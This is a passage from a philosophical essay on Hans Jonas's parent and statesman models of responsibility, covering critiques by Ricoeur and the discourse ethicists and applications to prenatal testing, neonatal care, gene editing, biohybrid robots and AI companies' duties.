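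Parenthood also gives people a motive that the Idea of Man does not. People are far more willing to make sacrifices for their children than for an idea, and concern for their children's future can lead them to care about what comes later. The statesman is needed because he can pass laws and protect a river, which humanity as a whole cannot do. For him, the duty to the Idea of Man becomes the task of keeping future statecraft possible.

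### Can biology support the argument?

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur published one of the best-known criticisms of Jonas's foundation in 1991. He doubted that a philosophy of biology was a sufficient basis for ethics. Biology can show that living things try to stay alive, but Jonas demands that future people not only survive but also live up to the idea of humanity. Ricoeur thought that human dignity and the search for the good needed a different kind of justification.

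Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux reply that Jonas never reduced life to staying the same. An organism keeps its identity only by constantly replacing its matter, so it depends on the world around it and must be open to it. Jonas thought that this openness increased through evolution, up to human beings. On this reading, the human ability to care about others has a long prehistory in simpler life.

The reply corrects a narrow reading of Jonas but does not remove Ricoeur's doubt, and Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux explicitly leave open whether biology can ground ethics. A bacterium is open to its surroundings because it needs food, but this does not explain why anyone else should care whether it survives. If every living thing that strives to survive had an equal claim on us, a doctor treating a newborn's infection would have to consider the bacteria's claims. Jonas obviously does not want this,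 so he has to rank forms of life, and he cannot base that ranking on striving alone, since all living things strive to live.

Jonas modelled responsibility on parenthood, but Farrell finds no account of reproduction in *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas's earlier book, which contains his philosophy of biology. Jonas described living things there as beings that feed, perceive, feel and move, and added that human beings also make images. Jeff Weiss, a student of the bioethicist Leon Kass, noticed the omission in a class around 1970, and Kass raised it with Jonas.

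According to Kass, Jonas called this the most serious objection anyone had yet raised. He answered that an individual can be alive without reproducing, as a celibate person is, or the last member of a species. He also gave an explanation that Kass considered more important, which was that while writing the book he had still been too influenced by Heidegger, who saw life mainly as a lonely project in the face of death. He said he would correct this if he rewrote the book, but he never did. Farrell finds part of the correction in a later essay on economics. There Jonas traces responsibility to reproduction, just as he traces need to metabolism, and argues that there would hardly be an economy if people did not have to provide for children.

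The omission matters because an organism that only feeds itself has no evident reason to care about another. An account of reproduction would help explain why parents respond so readily to a baby. But it would not justify the duty to care for the baby, since animals can reproduce without caring for their young. Most fish leave their eggs, and some animals eat their offspring. Jonas would still have to say why human parents ought to follow their instinct to care for a child and resist any impulse to abandon it.

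### Agreement in place of care

Karl-Otto Apel and his followers wanted to protect much of what Jonas did, but without his metaphysics. Their discourse ethics starts from what people do when they argue. Someone who seriously claims anything, even that there are no duties, offers reasons and expects others to judge those reasons. He treats the others as equals who can make claims of their own, and Apel held that anyone who argues against this equality already relies on it. In discourse ethics, the right norms are those that everyone affected could agree to in a free discussion.

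Burckhart, who defends this position against Jonas, denies that care is a rational basis for decisions. The objection is stronger in politics than in the family. A mother who cares about her baby knows she has to feed it, but a minister who cares about everyone may still not know whether to spend money on hospitals now or on sea walls for 2100. He needs a principle of justice to choose, and Wolfgang Kuhlmann, another member of this school, found none in Jonas's theory.

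Dietrich Böhler objected that Jonas concentrated on the object of responsibility and neglected the people to whom the responsible person has to justify his decisions. Burckhart finds this neglect clearest in Jonas's two models, because the parent and the statesman both stand above those they care for. He proposes a shared "co-responsibility", in which advocates represent those who cannot speak for themselves, including the unborn.

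Advocates could challenge a statesman who claimed to know what the future needs, and Jonas's theory lacks such a check. But an advocate for a newborn has to know what to ask for, and can find out only by considering what a helpless child needs, as its parents do. Discourse ethics also has to explain why a baby's interests count before the baby can take part in any discussion, while Jonas can simply point to its helplessness.

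Human extinction is also a problem for Apel's school, because if nobody is born after a certain date, the advocates have no future people to represent. Kuhlmann nevertheless thinks that discourse ethics can justify a duty to work for the survival of humanity. Burckhart bases this duty on the claim that people who argue must preserve the conditions that make argument possible. This is very close to Jonas's reasoning, with participants in discussion in place of bearers of responsibility. It is open to a similar objection, since I need other people in order to argue today, but my argument does not require anyone to exist in three hundred years.

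Discourse ethicists can answer that a claim to truth is open to anyone who might ever examine it, including people not yet born. But leaving a claim open to future critics does not oblige me to ensure that they will exist. Their approach does have the advantage of not assuming that life in nature has value, so people who reject Jonas's metaphysics can still accept it.

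## How the two models are used in the ethics of medicine and new technology

The newborn in Jonas's example needs food, warmth and someone to stay with it, and anyone who finds it knows what to do. Doctors and engineers face cases where what to do is much less clear, such as a fetus with a fatal disease or a machine with living muscle. Papers that apply Jonas to such cases often use the newborn or his general imperative and leave out the statesman.

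### Pregnancy and prenatal testing

Svenaeus (2017), in *Phenomenology of pregnancy and the ethics of abortion*, uses phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, to extend the example of the newborn to the fetus. He argues that a fetus makes a claim like the newborn's, though perhaps a weaker one, once it appears to the pregnant woman as another living being. This usually happens when she first feels it move, at 18 to 20 weeks. To be safe, he proposes week 16 as the limit for abortion on request.

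Early ultrasound complicates Svenaeus's proposal. Scans at 16 to 20 weeks fit his limit, but some countries now scan routinely at 10 to 12 weeks, and many parents put the pictures in the family album. Some early fetuses then count as children to be while others of the same age have no significant standing, which Svenaeus finds inconsistent. He would either lower the limit to the week of the scan or reserve early scans for high-risk pregnancies.

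Jonas's reasoning does not fit this proposal well. For Jonas, the baby's claim comes from its helplessness, and looking at the baby is only how people learn of the claim. A fetus does not become more dependent when its mother sees it on a screen. If helplessness alone were enough, the claim would begin long before week 16. But anyone can feed an abandoned baby, whereas before about 22 weeks only the pregnant woman can keep the fetus alive, with her own body. Jonas's example of the newborn involves no such demand, so it cannot show how to weigh the fetus's claim against hers. Svenaeus notes that Jonas never presented a consistent view on abortion.

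The same claim can support abortion. If a test finds Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, parents who look ahead to the child's life may think it irresponsible to continue the pregnancy. Svenaeus agrees, and he thinks the claim may become an obligation to abort in the most severe cases. He is more hesitant about Down's syndrome, because many people with it live happily and prenatal tests cannot predict how severe it will be.

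The parent model supports looking ahead in this way, but it does not establish how much suffering would justify preventing a birth. Svenaeus answers that question with his own account of suffering, which someone who had never read Jonas could use to reach the same conclusion.

### Extremely premature infants

A baby born before 28 weeks is as helpless as Jonas's newborn, but it is often unclear what would be good for it. Most of those who are resuscitated survive without serious lasting harm, but some survive with major disabilities, and doctors cannot reliably tell at birth which will happen. *How do physicians perceive quality of life?* (Einaudi, Gire and colleagues, 2015) discusses a survey of 78 French heads of obstetric, neonatal and paediatric neurology departments. Nearly 90 percent of respondents would consider withholding treatment if the child's quality of life were compromised.

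Einaudi and colleagues take from Jonas the question of what will happen to the child if I do not look after it, and his "heuristics of fear", the idea that fear should alert us to what is vulnerable. They conclude that when a baby's future quality of life would be very poor, deciding not to resuscitate can itself be a duty of responsibility.

Jonas's newborn alone supports the opposite conclusion, because a baby will die if nobody looks after it. Fear does not settle the matter either, because the doctors fear both the suffering that treatment may cause and treating some lives as not worth living. Jonas's rule of giving more weight to the bad forecast does not help until someone decides whether death or severe disability is worse, and he meant the rule for dangers to humanity as a whole. Forecasts made at birth may also be too gloomy, since the effects of prematurity on quality of life seem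 to lessen over time.

The article's conclusion therefore rests mainly on judgements about quality of life and on the sociologist Max Weber's ethics of responsibility. Under this ethics, people must answer for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and are allowed to compromise.

The parent model is more useful for thinking about how far a doctor's responsibility extends. For Jonas, that responsibility is partial and ends with the treatment. But a doctor who resuscitates a very premature baby knows that the decision may shape the child's whole life, and Einaudi and colleagues want doctors to consider that life outside the hospital too. This brings the doctor closer to a parent's total responsibility. Still, the doctor will not raise the child, which is a good reason to give the parents a large say. Einaudi and colleagues recommend asking for the parents' views without burdening them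 with the decision.

### An illustration: heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants will inherit. It involves both models because parents decide for one child and a government sets the rule for everyone. For example, a man might have two copies of the gene variant that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that usually begins in middle age. Every child he conceived would inherit one copy and would almost certainly fall ill. Choosing among embryos would not help, since all of them would carry the variant. If he and his wife wanted a clinic to correct it in an embryo, the government would have to decide whether to allow this.

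| | The couple, deciding for one child | The government, deciding for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Totality** | They have to weigh the disease against accidental changes to other genes, a lifetime of check-ups and how the child may feel about the edit. | It has to consider safety, but also who could afford the treatment and how permission would affect people who live with the disease. |
| **Continuity** | They will have to tell the child about the edit and about the illness in the family, and help with whatever follows. | It needs a register of edited people that later governments will maintain, and it should remember the forced sterilisation laws of the twentieth century. |
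| **Future-directedness** | They want the child to reach old age and make its own choices, including whether to have children who inherit the edit. | It has to ask what clinics will offer once the technique is routine, and whether an unnoticed error could spread through many families. |

The two decisions conflict most sharply over the future. For the couple, the bad forecast is Huntington's disease, which is nearly certain. For the government, it is an inherited error or a gradual move towards designing children. These are much less certain but could affect many more people and be hard to reverse. If both follow Jonas's rule about bad forecasts, the couple will want the edit and the government will want to forbid it. The couple may also put their own child first, while the government must not favour one family.

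If the couple had not yet conceived, a ban would not deprive any existing child of care. They could adopt or use donated sperm, and Jonas held that nobody has a claim to come into existence. But giving a child the version of a gene that most people already have hardly endangers genuine human life, which his imperative protects. Svenaeus mentions that Jonas opposed cloning and genetic enhancement, but that opposition does not settle this case because the edit would prevent a disease.

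A government could license such edits for fatal diseases and forbid all others, if it had good reason to think its successors would keep to that limit. The two models help both sides see what they have to consider, but Jonas gives no rule for deciding between a responsible parent and a responsible statesman who disagree.

### Robots with living parts

Biohybrid robots combine living cells, often muscle, with engineered parts. *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues, 2024) applies four ethical theories, including Jonas's, to imagined cases involving these robots. In one case, rich people who want to be stronger buy artificial arms that contain muscle from living animals. The article argues that Jonas's ethics could allow such arms for people with disabilities, who have a real need, but not for enhancement. In another case, household robots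 become so complex that people wonder whether they feel pain. According to the article, Jonas would hold that these robots have intrinsic value because they are alive, and that people must protect them.

This argument draws on Jonas's general ethics, not on the parent or the statesman. It depends on his claim that living things are ends in themselves, but it applies the claim too quickly, because for Jonas an organism keeps itself alive. A strip of muscle that technicians feed and stimulate consists of living cells, but the robot around it does nothing to stay alive. Another imagined robot in the article draws nutrients from the water as it cleans the sea, which brings it closer to being an organism. Even if it were alive, that would not establish how much protection it deserves.

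The parent model could apply to engineers who build a creature that depends on them. Like parents, they have created the need they are asked to meet. This gives them a responsibility for the creature that other people do not share, provided it is the kind of being that can be cared for.

### Inventions as children

In *The old-new meaning of the researcher's responsibility*, Grinbaum (2015) calls the innovator's responsibility "quasi-parental" and political. The article draws on a 2013 chapter he wrote with Christopher Groves. Parents owe it to others not to raise children who ignore their responsibilities, and Grinbaum thinks innovators similarly have to build good conduct into technologies that will act beyond their control. The designers of a delivery robot, for example, would have to make it give way to pedestrians.

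Grinbaum compares the technology to a child, but the innovator's duty is to the people it will affect. Parents in Jonas's model care for the child for its own sake, so Grinbaum's innovator is closer to Jonas's sculptor, whose work matters because of the people who see it. Grinbaum cites Jonas for the idea that our responsibility to future generations is unprecedented, but doubts that this calls for an entirely new kind of responsibility.

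The duty not to release dangerous products can be justified without the comparison with parents, but the comparison suggests that the duty continues after release. Grinbaum illustrates this with two stories. In the first, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem, an artificial man, to protect the city's Jews. When it turns violent, the community tells him to stop it, and he is able to unmake it. In the second, Victor Frankenstein cannot undo his creation and keeps silent about it, even when an innocent person faces execution for one of its killings.

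The political half of Grinbaum's account comes from Hannah Arendt, not from Jonas's statesman. Arendt holds that belonging to a group they cannot leave by choice can make people collectively responsible for something they have not done. Grinbaum argues that specialists in quantum theory therefore share political responsibility for a world with nuclear weapons, even if they never worked on one. Arendt's idea suits scientists better than the model of the statesman does, because most scientists have little power individually. But it leaves unclear which of them has to act, whereas a statesman's office makes that clear.

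*Responsibility without care?*, a blog post from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also asks researchers to imagine their research as their child. It argues that people have to care about their research before they can feel responsible for it. Jonas similarly thought it hard to take responsibility for something one does not love. However, researchers who love a project may be the last to notice that it is dangerous, so they also need to care about the people it could harm.

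### Care and survival in the ethics of AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the imperative of responsibility* (Vallor and Ganesh, 2023) discusses "responsibility gaps", which arise when AI systems do things that do not fit existing ways of holding people responsible. It describes responsibility as "a relational practice of social care in the exercise of power", which responds to other people's vulnerability to that power. On this view, when a technology creates new power, society has to create responsible roles to match it.

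One historical example is steamboat engineering. Boilers on American steamboats often exploded. In 1852 Congress required inspectors to test them and engineers to hold a licence, which made particular people responsible for a boiler's condition.

Vallor and Ganesh's account shares Jonas's link between power and vulnerability, but its conclusion does not depend on the parent or the statesman. This is partly an advantage, because an adult whose loan application depends on an algorithm is vulnerable without being like a child, so the objection that Jonas's models are paternalistic has much less force here. The model of the statesman would still add a concern for people who are not yet born and cannot complain to a regulator.

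Other work on AI uses only Jonas's imperative that humanity must continue. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) proposes five values to guide AI systems: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. It cites Jonas in support of survival and argues that it would be absurd to value extinction, because nobody would be left to value anything. This argument shows that valuing requires people (or something like them), but not that there must always be someone to do it.

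*La Última Frontera de la Filosofía* (Moreta Reyes, 2025) combines Jonas's ideas with Derek Parfit's and with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. It takes from Jonas the duty to ensure that humanity continues, and from Parfit a way of reasoning about it. But Jonas and longtermism fit together less well than the article suggests, because longtermists give great weight to the enormous number of people who could live in the future, while Jonas's duty does not depend on numbers.

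### Is an AI company a statesman or a contractor?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with 24 AI risks. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible. The experts also gave governance actors high ratings, but rated users and other affected people as moderately responsible at most. One expert explained that developers decide a model's design and default settings. This agrees with Jonas's view that responsibility follows power.

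*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls technologists an important class of moral actor and cites Jonas in support of an ethics that matches the power of technology. It uses his general idea without the figures of the parent and the statesman. However, it holds that technologists have a responsibility to do good things that would otherwise be impossible. This goes beyond preventing harm and is closer to the statesman's concern for the good life.

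A company that develops powerful AI resembles a statesman in some ways. It chose to seek power, and its products may change schools, workplaces and elections at the same time. But most of its formal duties are those of a contractor. It has to provide what its customers paid for and obey the law, and it may withdraw a product or close down, whereas a government cannot stop looking after its citizens. Its responsibility is also less than total, since a company that sells a tutoring system has to care how the system affects pupils but does not have to make sure they are fed.

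The role of contractor fits an AI company worst in relation to the future, because the company's products may affect people who never signed a contract with it. A babysitter is a better comparison than either a statesman or an ordinary contractor, because the parents pay the babysitter, but the babysitter's duty to care for the child doesn't depend on the pay. An AI company similarly has non-reciprocal duties to everyone its power can affect, including people not yet born, and it cannot remove these duties by leaving them out of its terms of service.

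Calling the company a statesman would go too far, because a company that took charge of the whole community's good would be claiming an authority that voters had not given it and could not take away. It is better for elected governments to keep total responsibility and hold companies to a partial responsibility that covers all the effects of their products.

### AI as the child, or as the mother

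For Jonas, future people are the dependants and technology is a danger to them. Some authors now compare the AI system itself to a child. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the flexible, wide-ranging intelligence of humans, and doubts that such intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves.

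Klotz argues that if AGI systems were conscious, their makers would have duties to them like those parents have to their children. The makers would have created the systems without their consent and shaped how they think, so they would have to ask whether the systems could live well, and even whether existing was in the systems' interest.

Klotz takes this comparison from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who developed it in 2015. He cites Jonas only for the precautionary principle, which he uses to argue that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable.

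Klotz could not easily draw on Jonas for support, because Jonas holds that only living beings can be objects of responsibility, whereas Klotz's argument depends on consciousness. If a computer could feel pain without being alive, Klotz would say that we had duties to it, and Jonas would deny it. Jonas's condition then seems too narrow, since pain matters to whoever feels it, alive or not. A defender of Jonas could reply that only living beings can feel pain, but the example of the newborn does not show this.

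Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reversed the comparison in 2025 by proposing to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care for people as a mother does for her baby. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, replies that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In Balogh's small simulated world, people ask for water, and a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to judge actions by their effects on whoever receives it. The child also gets rewards for a task of its own, but a separate rule blocks harmful actions however large those rewards become. With these protections, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Balogh does not guarantee this result for worlds outside those specified in advance.

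Balogh's network is a child only in that it is taught, and it has to care for the people who need water. This fits one part of Jonas's parental task, which is to raise someone who will look after others. But unlike a child who grows up to be responsible, the network cannot choose to act irresponsibly, because a rule blocks harmful actions.

Hinton's proposal is further from Jonas because it puts living adults in the baby's place. The objection that citizens are not infants applies more strongly to it than to Jonas's statesman. A statesman is no more capable than many of the people he governs, and they can replace him. Parents raise a child to manage without them one day, but people could not expect to outgrow a mother who was always more intelligent than they were.
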